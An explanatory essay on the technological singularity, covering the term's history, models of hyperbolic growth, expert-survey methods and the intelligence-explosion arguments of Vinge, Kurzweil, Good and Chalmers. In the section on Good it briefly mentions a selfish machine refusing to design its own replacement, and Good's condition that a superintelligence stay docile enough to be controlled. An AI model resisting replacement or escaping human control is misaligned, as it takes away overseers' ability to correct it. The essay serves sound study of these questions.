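# The technological singularity as an intelligence explosion, and what surveys of experts have measured

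## The word "singularity", the growth it describes, and how expert surveys work

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in the history of technology, after which human life would no longer continue as people know it. Writers borrowed the word from mathematics in the 1950s and have since differed on what would change and why. The novelist Vernor Vinge meant a point past which nobody can foresee events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a date for it by extrapolating trends in accelerating technology. Many who use the word today mean the chain reaction that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines.

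Two experts can therefore both say that the singularity is coming but expect very different futures. Suppose the first expects technology to keep speeding up for the rest of the century, with people in charge throughout and no machine ever designing its own successor. The second expects decades of slow progress, until a laboratory's AI system rebuilds itself within months into something far beyond human ability. Each rejects the other's forecast, yet a survey that asks whether the singularity is coming would record both answers as yes. Two people who expect the same future can also give opposite answers, because only one of them would call it a singularity.

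Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complained that the term "singularity" had picked up "an unfortunately large number of meanings". He added that the word is misleading, since some readers take it to mean a literal infinity and dismiss the subject as unphysical.

### A word from mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being defined. For example, the function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. When people say that 1/x "goes to infinity" at zero, they mean that it grows past any finite number as x gets close to zero.

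The earliest known use of "singularity" applied to technology is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on game theory and the first electronic computers and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

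This is weak evidence for what von Neumann believed. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not present the sentence as von Neumann's own words. Ulam (1957) described the first draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The passage also contains nothing about intelligent machines, so nobody can fairly cite it as an early statement of the intelligence explosion.

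The adjective "essential" may matter, though. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value rather than simply growing. One page later, Ulam says that von Neumann's great knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. That method cannot supply a value at a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and it would be easy to read too much into them, but "essential singularity" fits a breakdown of forecasting at least as well as it fits a quantity growing to infinity.

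### Three ways to grow

Most later discussion has been about the quantity that shoots up. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

Here x is whatever is growing (a population, the speed of computers, some measure of machine ability), dx/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall pace, and a sets how strongly the present size of x affects its growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k·x^a. This rate stays constant if a is zero, rises as x grows if a is positive, and falls as x grows if a is negative.

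Solving the equation turns this into dates. For a = 0 the answer is the familiar exponential, x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. It doubles at equal intervals and has a finite value at every date, however distant. For any other a, moving the x terms to one side and integrating gives

x = (x₀^(−a) − a·k·t)^(−1/a)

When a is positive, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·k·x₀^a). Raising zero to a negative power is division by zero again, so x has a singularity at that date. Growth that reaches infinity in finite time is usually called hyperbolic growth. When a is negative, the bracket gets larger, and x grows forever but more slowly than any exponential.

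If k = 0.01 a year, a = 1, and x = 1 at the start, the solution is x = 100/(100 − t).

| | a = −½ | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for the first doubling | 82.8 | 69.3 | 50 |
| Years for the second | 117.2 | 69.3 | 25 |
| Years for the third | 165.7 | 69.3 | 12.5 |
| Value at year 50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Value at year 99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| Infinite at | never | never | year 100 |

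In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

The three columns look much alike for the first fifty years. Someone who measured x with an error of 20 per cent could hardly tell them apart in year 50, although one of them reaches infinity just fifty years later. A small positive a is even harder to detect. With a = 0.1, the first doubling takes 67 years, against 69 for the exponential, and x becomes infinite in year 1000. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive a eventually produces a singularity.

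In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used twenty-four population estimates from year 0 to 1958, and the best-fitting exponent was close to a = 1, the case in the right-hand column. The calculation was hypothetical, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster assumed no great disaster and an unlimited supply of food. The curve predicted population well for a while, and Willms notes that in 1994 the actual population was above it.

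But the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette. Under a = 1 the rate has to keep rising with the population, so the process the curve described had begun to change. Their own fits also show that such data determine the date only loosely. They could set the singularity at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and still capture the acceleration. When they left the date free, the fit to population gave 2078, and a more elaborate model gave 2052, plus or minus ten years.

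### Why no real quantity gets there

Johansen and Sornette call an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth", and physical limits must also stop the growth of any other real quantity before the blow-up date. In the worked example, x passes one million with less than an hour of the century left, and no physical process could follow the formula through that hour. Sandberg gives more general bounds. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of elapsed time, so anything that needs material resources must eventually slow to roughly that pace. Knowledge is less obviously limited, but physics caps how much information a region can hold. The cap for a system of one kilogram and one metre is around 10^43 bits.

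Some growth economists have treated the hyperbolic model as worthless because it reaches infinity at a finite date, and have chosen equations for the growth of knowledge that rule this out. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time to be useful, and can match present or near-future growth before it leaves its range. Exponential models, for example, are still used for bacteria even though the bacteria eventually fill the dish. On this view, something else must take over before the date at which the model reaches infinity. Johansen and Sornette similarly read that date as a sign of an approaching change of regime. The argument supports using the model where it fits, but gives no reason to think that it fits any particular technology.

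*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI, goes further in distinguishing fast growth from infinite growth. Its author doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The essay also shows that a quantity can outgrow every exponential yet remain finite at every date. If dx/dt = x·log x, for example, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, about 170 after two and more than a million after three.

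A second obstacle is that improvement arrives in steps. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that if machines did the research that doubles computing speed, each doubling would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the third six months, so the whole infinite series would end after four years, just as the doublings in the table end after a hundred. But this requires the time needed to design and build each new generation to shrink towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if there is any minimum time per step, however short, there is no singularity, no matter how large the gain at each step. Training a model or manufacturing a chip almost certainly has such a minimum. So people who forecast a technological singularity are very rarely forecasting a mathematical one, and most of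 what they forecast could still happen without infinite growth.

### Four terms the surveys and arguments rely on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and some researchers object to defining it by tasks at all. François Chollet, for example, has argued that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new abilities, which a list of tasks already mastered does not measure.

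Superintelligence is an intellect far above the best human minds in almost every field, but even this term is sometimes used loosely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) uses it to mean human-level machine intelligence that recursively improves itself, a meaning that includes a claim about how superintelligence would arise.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term used in surveys for AI at or above human level, and its definition varies between surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues defined it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether this was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

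Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves the AI systems that will make the next improvement. It does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

### How a timing survey works

A timing survey asks a group of people when some event will happen, or how likely it is by some date. Researchers first have to choose the group. Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found 20,066 email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, about 15 per cent of the addresses that worked. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views on it. Gruetzemacher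 and colleagues instead picked attendees at random at three conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete questionnaires from 406 addresses.

Neither group is a neutral sample of experts. The choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected, and respondents at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that samples of AI researchers may lean towards people who are optimistic about their field. It treats the fact that no expert has a track record of forecasting AGI as a more serious weakness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to gauge forecasting skill by adding four questions about events due within three years, including the arrival of highly automated cars. This is a sensible check, but skill at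 forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to forecasting fifty years ahead.

The headline result of a survey is usually the median 50% year. Each respondent names, or implies, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the median is the middle answer when these are sorted from earliest to latest. If five people answer 2032, 2038, 2045, 2090 and "never", the median is 2045. The person who answered 2045 still gives even odds that the event comes later or not at all, and the other four disagree widely. A median can be calculated when some answers are "never", but an average of years cannot.

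Some published "50% years" come from an averaged probability curve rather than a median of this sort. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent and fitted a smooth probability curve to them. They then averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50 per cent. The two methods can give different dates because a respondent who thinks the event very unlikely can shift an average much more than a median. Suppose three respondents put the chance of the event by 2045 at 60, 50 and 1 per cent. The median 50% year is 2045, but the average probability by then is 37 per cent, so the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent later.

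Surveys also collect the points in two ways. In the fixed-years form, respondents give the probability that something will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years form has repeatedly produced later dates, by a margin large enough to matter. A respondent with a settled view would describe the same curve either way, so someone who gives a 50 per cent chance within 20 years should also say that the chance will reach 50 per cent in 20 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave each to a random half of their sample and weighted the halves equally.

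Some questions are conditional on an earlier event. To ask about an intelligence explosion, Grace and colleagues had respondents suppose that HLMI already exists and judge what would follow within two years or within thirty, so the answers contain no calendar date. A researcher who expects HLMI in five years can give the same reply as one who expects it in two hundred, or one who doubts it will ever come. To get a date, a reader has to combine two answers. If the chance of HLMI by some year is 40 per cent, and the chance of an explosion within two years of HLMI is 25 per cent, then the chance that HLMI arrives by that year and an explosion follows within two more is 10 per cent. This calculation assumes that the 25 per cent would be the same whether HLMI came early or late.

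## Vinge and Kurzweil: a limit on prediction and a date for accelerating change

Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, credits Vinge and then Kurzweil with popularizing the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about how much people can predict about what would follow it.

### Vinge from 1983 to 1993

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he calls a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine Omni his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the main passage, which SF Dictionary's *Singularity* reproduces, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed this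 prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways to create it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or a large network might do so together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

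Vinge based most of his forecast on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades and which he expected to keep improving. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because a forecast of "within thirty years" can be renewed indefinitely, and one critic had noted that AI enthusiasts had already been making it for thirty years. In notes added in 2003, Vinge still found the range reasonable. He also thought that the singularity could start with people improved by computers, and that this was probably a much easier route than building an AI from nothing.

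The essay claims that minds greater than human ones are coming soon, that progress will then run away, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and that people's existing models of the world will stop working at that point. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, since superhuman minds might improve slowly. Even if progress does run away, people might be able to foresee where it ends, so the third claim doesn't follow from the second. Vinge wavered over which claim defines the Singularity, calling its essence superhumanity in one place and the intellectual runaway in another.

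Vinge argued for the runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would be another step of the same kind. Vinge saw no reason why the resulting progress would not include designing even more intelligent minds, which is Good's argument.

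In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected criticism of Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He reports that he invited 34 people to comment, that 13 did, and that Vinge replied before a two-week open debate by email. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the analogy in part of that debate. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of brains, while computers had become enormously faster over a century with little effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still be too small a share of all thinking to matter, but could outweigh human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, present trends in computing would give a world economy that doubles about every two years. That growth would be extraordinary, but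 slower than the enormous changes within days or months that Vinge had described.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen, imagined that superhuman minds arrived and progress ran away but people could still predict the result. He asked whether this would mean that there had been no singularity, or that Vinge had misunderstood its nature. Vinge replied by reducing his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a while, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He now called very fast change only a plausible side effect, so by 1998 his concept included the limit on prediction but not runaway progress.

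### Testing the prediction limit

An article at Mind Matters (2019) presents the argument for a limit as a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be at least as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all of its decisions.

This argument proves less than Vinge needs, because we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A beginner at chess cannot predict a world champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the champion. If the beginner spreads his guesses evenly over thirty legal moves, each gets a probability of about 3 per cent. Yet he can be more than 99 per cent sure that the champion will win. The stronger the champion, the safer this forecast is. Mind Matters quotes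 a remark that intelligence combines unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes.

In the chess example, the beginner can predict the result because the beginner knows the champion wants to win. If the champion had decided to lose, the same skill would produce a loss and the forecast would be wrong. To predict what a superhuman mind will achieve, people would also have to know its goals, which no set of rules specifies.

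Bostrom tried to fill this gap in his comment on Vinge. He argued that people will create or become the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. He thought only a fairly small number of values were likely. A mind with enough power would push the world towards whatever state contains the most of what it values, so forecasters can list the likely end states even if they cannot predict how the world will reach them. Bostrom also thought that some predictions hold across many goals. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to obey ordinary economic logic.

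Bostrom admitted that someone might know the system's value and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would maximise it. A larger weakness is that the argument depends on the builders giving the system the values they intended. He allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this, and forecasters would then have no list of likely values to work from. Predicting the outcome therefore depends largely on controlling the system's values.

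The limit on prediction also depends on how the new minds differ from ours. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. If the new minds were only weakly superhuman, people would still recognise their motives and methods, and the limit would come from little more than their speed. The strong claim therefore requires strong superhumanity, and Vinge supported that claim mainly by comparing people with goldfish or chimpanzees.

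Hanson rejected the comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no capacity for abstract thought, whereas people have general language and logic, and a growing science of minds. A creature with these tools can understand much about a more capable one, even if slowly. Groups of people also understand systems too complex for any single person. Hanson expected the future to be gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has been.

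Finney argued in the email debate that even insects predict people tolerably well at the level of detail insects can represent. Butterflies fly away from large animals, which saves some of them from human collectors, and lice have long thrived on human bodies. People might similarly draw simple, correct conclusions about minds they could never understand. But a butterfly's habit of fleeing large animals does not protect it from a new insecticide. Simple conclusions may likewise fail to predict the outcomes people most want to predict, such as whether they survive.

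Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and would simply have extraordinarily good intuition because so much work went on beneath it. He had taken a much stronger position in 1995, when he told Wired that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet.

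Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the milder claim hard to dispute. Soon afterwards he complained that Vinge's concept now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Both reactions seem fair, since the milder claim is credible but gives a forecaster little to work with. The strong claim, that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, conflicts with Vinge's own predictions in 1993 that intelligent machines would not remain humanity's tools and that human extinction was possible. Bostrom objected that such ignorance would leave nobody with a reason to steer towards a good outcome, but this applies only to the strong claim. Vinge agreed that speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow.

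Vinge said more clearly than most forecasters what would count against his prediction. His 1993 essay describes a world in which hardware performance levels off because engineers cannot automate the complexity of designing it. Machines there are very powerful, but nothing ever "wakes up". In 1998 he added a half-serious law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount. He thought a long run of failed large software projects would be one sign of this, and that a sign against it would be engineers turning to unpredictable, biological methods to get performance out of powerful hardware. Today's large neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit the latter description quite well.

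None of these signs tests the prediction limit itself, because superhuman minds might be easy to forecast. People could check one consequence of the mild claim in advance. If progress becomes less understandable as machines contribute more to it, forecasts made ten years ahead, for instance, should become less accurate. Steady or improving accuracy would count against the claim.

In the email debate, Michael Lorrey proposed that the singularity is a horizon that moves away as people become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became greater than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. Kurzweil builds his account on the possibility that people will change along with their machines.

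### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this change to the law of accelerating returns, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies to any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses. Engineers design new computers with existing ones, so each generation makes the next easier to build. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

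Kurzweil puts this into a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computation:

dW/dt = c·N·W

With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially at a rate g, starting from N = 1, the solution is

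W = W₀·exp[(c/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. (The formula printed in Kurzweil's essay raises a power to a power, which gives only t² in the exponent, but the curve he fits to the data has the correct form.) Like an ordinary exponential, it has no singular point. Kurzweil himself says that the growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to people with today's minds.

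His description of the law implies faster growth than his equations. In the equations, spending rises over time regardless of what happens to computers. If spending rose with W instead, as his description of the second loop suggests, growth would be hyperbolic and the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

To estimate the curve, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He found that the computing speed a dollar buys had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted the formula

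calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

which gives the following values.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 49 months |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

He then compared these numbers with the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2023, and 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, enough for ten billion brains, in about 2049.

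In the book, Kurzweil brings this forward a little, predicting that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. He takes 10^26 as the capacity of all human brains together and assumes that the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That would buy a billion $1,000 machines, so the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considers this change profound enough to set the Singularity at 2045.

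Kurzweil could have chosen another threshold. On the 2001 curve, requiring a million times human capacity instead of a billion would move the date about seven years earlier. By the same arithmetic, underestimating the brain's capacity a thousandfold would delay the date by only about seven years. Kurzweil stresses that such errors matter little, and he is right about the arithmetic. But 2045 is the year in which a hardware curve crosses a threshold he chose, and it is a further claim that human life will be transformed then.

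*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, separates Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI from his forecast for 2045. He has often repeated that by 2029 an AI will match people at every task they perform. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. Survey dates for human-level AI can therefore be compared only with his 2029 forecast.

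Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone would not produce human abilities. In the 2001 essay, he expects the software to come mainly from copying the brain, with microscopic robots scanning it from inside by 2030. He predicts that most of people's intelligence will be nonbiological once they have merged with machines, but he still regards the result as human civilisation. He also rejects the limit on prediction, arguing that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity and will understand more of it as they become smarter. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps both dates and again makes the merger with AI the central event.

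### Objections to the law

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. An exponential curve has no mathematical knee, because any stretch of it has the same shape as any other after a change of scale. Where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If the vertical axis covers a range a hundred times as large, the bend appears between six and seven doublings later.

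Kurzweil can answer that the knee is relative to something outside the curve. In his parable, lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, and seven more doublings cover it all. The last few doublings are special because of the size of the lake. The human brain might serve as a similar reference point for computing, which is roughly how he uses it. However, the size of the lake also limits how far the lilies can spread.

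The physicist Theodore Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential but levels off as it nears a ceiling, and that an observer in the early part cannot tell the two apart. Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he says that when one method of computing reaches its limit, another takes over, so computing power continues to grow exponentially. Computing had already gone through five methods, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected physical limits to matter only after this century.

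Four successful changes of technology show that the end of one technology need not end the trend, but they do not show that the next replacement will arrive in time. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over by about 2019, but silicon still does nearly all the world's computing. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched at $999 in 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 standard operations per second, or about 1.8 × 10^15 at its lowest precision. Even the higher figure is nearly thirty times below Kurzweil's 2001 curve. A defender could say that this puts computing only four to nine years behind schedule. The doubling time is a more serious concern, because the law requires it to keep shrinking. A doubling time that stayed constant or lengthened across several generations of hardware would be evidence against the double exponential, and a long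 halt with no new method would be evidence against the law as a whole.

The evidence from outside computing is much weaker. Kurzweil lists milestones from the first cells, which took billions of years to evolve, through the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to the World Wide Web, and notes that the gaps between them shrink. Some of the charts in his book use lists of milestones compiled by Modis, who became one of the main critics of Kurzweil's conclusions. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list will tend to include more of them even if nothing has accelerated. One popular kind of chart plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the first of the two happened. If an event happened a thousand years ago and another has followed it, the gap between them cannot exceed a thousand years, so part of the chart's downward slope is guaranteed.

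Choosing what to measure raises a similar problem. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Alexander Chislenko observed that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is then the hottest trend. Population had been one such measure, followed by energy use. Vinge agreed but thought that computing deserved special attention because it has a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence. This reply helps Vinge more than Kurzweil, since it justifies watching computers because of what they might lead to but doesn't support a general law of acceleration across all technology.

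Kurzweil's unit of "progress" is also unclear. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. His total is right only if each entire decade is counted at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The difference hardly matters, because nobody can measure either number.

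Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, said in a 2007 interview that books like Kurzweil's blend solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it is hard to separate them. This is a thin argument, but it describes the difficulty well. Kurzweil's computing data are solid and cover a century, but they are far from enough to support his law of all evolution or his date for the merger.

### World growth as one curve or several

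Economic history offers another way to test for acceleration, since population and output are at least measurable. The population equation that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. They reasoned that people who communicate act as one large coalition against nature, so that a larger population can grow faster. In the versions that economists prefer, more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. Unlike Kurzweil's curves, this one does have a singular point. It has also failed. For the start of 2026 it gives more than 200 billion people, and the actual number is a little over 8 billion. Rising incomes no longer lead to larger families, which breaks the loop.

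Hanson fitted similar historical data with a sequence of exponentials in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, growth stays fairly steady for a long time and then jumps to a much faster rate. Bostrom gives Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years under industry. The last figure describes the industrial mode alone. The world economy grows more slowly because Hanson treats it as still a mixture of farming and industry.

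The economy thus grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Another jump of similar size would make it double every nine to sixteen days, and Bostrom puts the doubling time at about two weeks. Hanson estimates that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred, or roughly eight doublings, during each earlier mode. At two weeks each, eight doublings would take less than four months.

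This is fast enough for almost anyone's idea of a singularity, although no quantity becomes infinite and the pattern does not show what would cause the jump. The forecast also rests on only two transitions and on necessarily rough estimates of hunter-gatherer output. Hanson presented it as a weak suggestion. Bostrom puts little weight on it and thinks the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on such extrapolations.

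The two models make different predictions about the years before a transition. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes less time than the last, so decades of steady or slowing growth are evidence against it. Hanson's model predicts steady growth until shortly before a jump, so steady growth is almost no evidence about whether a jump is coming. A gradual acceleration spread over a century would be evidence against his model. So would an industrial economy that grew well beyond another few-hundredfold increase without a faster mode appearing. An increase of that size takes about eight doublings, which would last half a century even at one doubling every 6.3 years.

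## Good and Chalmers: machines that design better machines

Hanson's sequence of growth modes does not explain what would make the economy jump to a faster one. In the 1960s, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, had proposed machines that take over the work of designing machines as a possible cause.

### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a volume of scientific speculation, Good (1962) described how engineers might build a machine that designs better machines. They would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach the level of a human baby. A further small percentage of the cost would take them to "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design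 a much larger and more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively from then on, by which he meant far faster than any science had before.

The plan depends heavily on that small percentage. If going from an ordinary mind to Newton's requires little, a slightly better designer can soon produce a much better one. Good had no data on this, and he listed reasons for doubt. Machines might hit a ceiling and remain useful only for tasks that need a huge memory and a little intelligence, though he thought the odds were against it. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries do. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so Good proposed letting it improve itself. He guessed the date would be 1978.

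Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

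Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote him. Good did not call this a singularity, although Ulam's obituary of von Neumann had used the word seven years earlier.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it is better than people at building machines, it should be able to build something better than itself. But these steps don't establish how much better the next machine will be. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because a long series of improvements can still add up to very little.

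The argument is also conditional. It describes what would follow if people built an ultraintelligent machine, but gives no reason to expect that they will. Good separately forecast that they would, more probably than not, build one within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He was wrong about the date, but this does not count against the argument.

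### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the word "singularity" for Good's explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

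1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line of the argument also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop creating them would be a defeater. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if every obstacle to a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

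Chalmers also set loose time limits. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone who thinks superintelligence is 150 years away can accept the whole argument.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, reply that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine that only appeared superintelligent would change the world just as much.

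Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

#### From AI to AI+

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because once an emulation is accurate, more accuracy only gives a closer copy of the same mind.

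Machine learning looks much more extendible. If a learning algorithm and some training produce a human-level system, developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers also thought a non-extendible method could lead to an extendible one. For example, emulated brains on fast hardware could do the research that finds a better approach.

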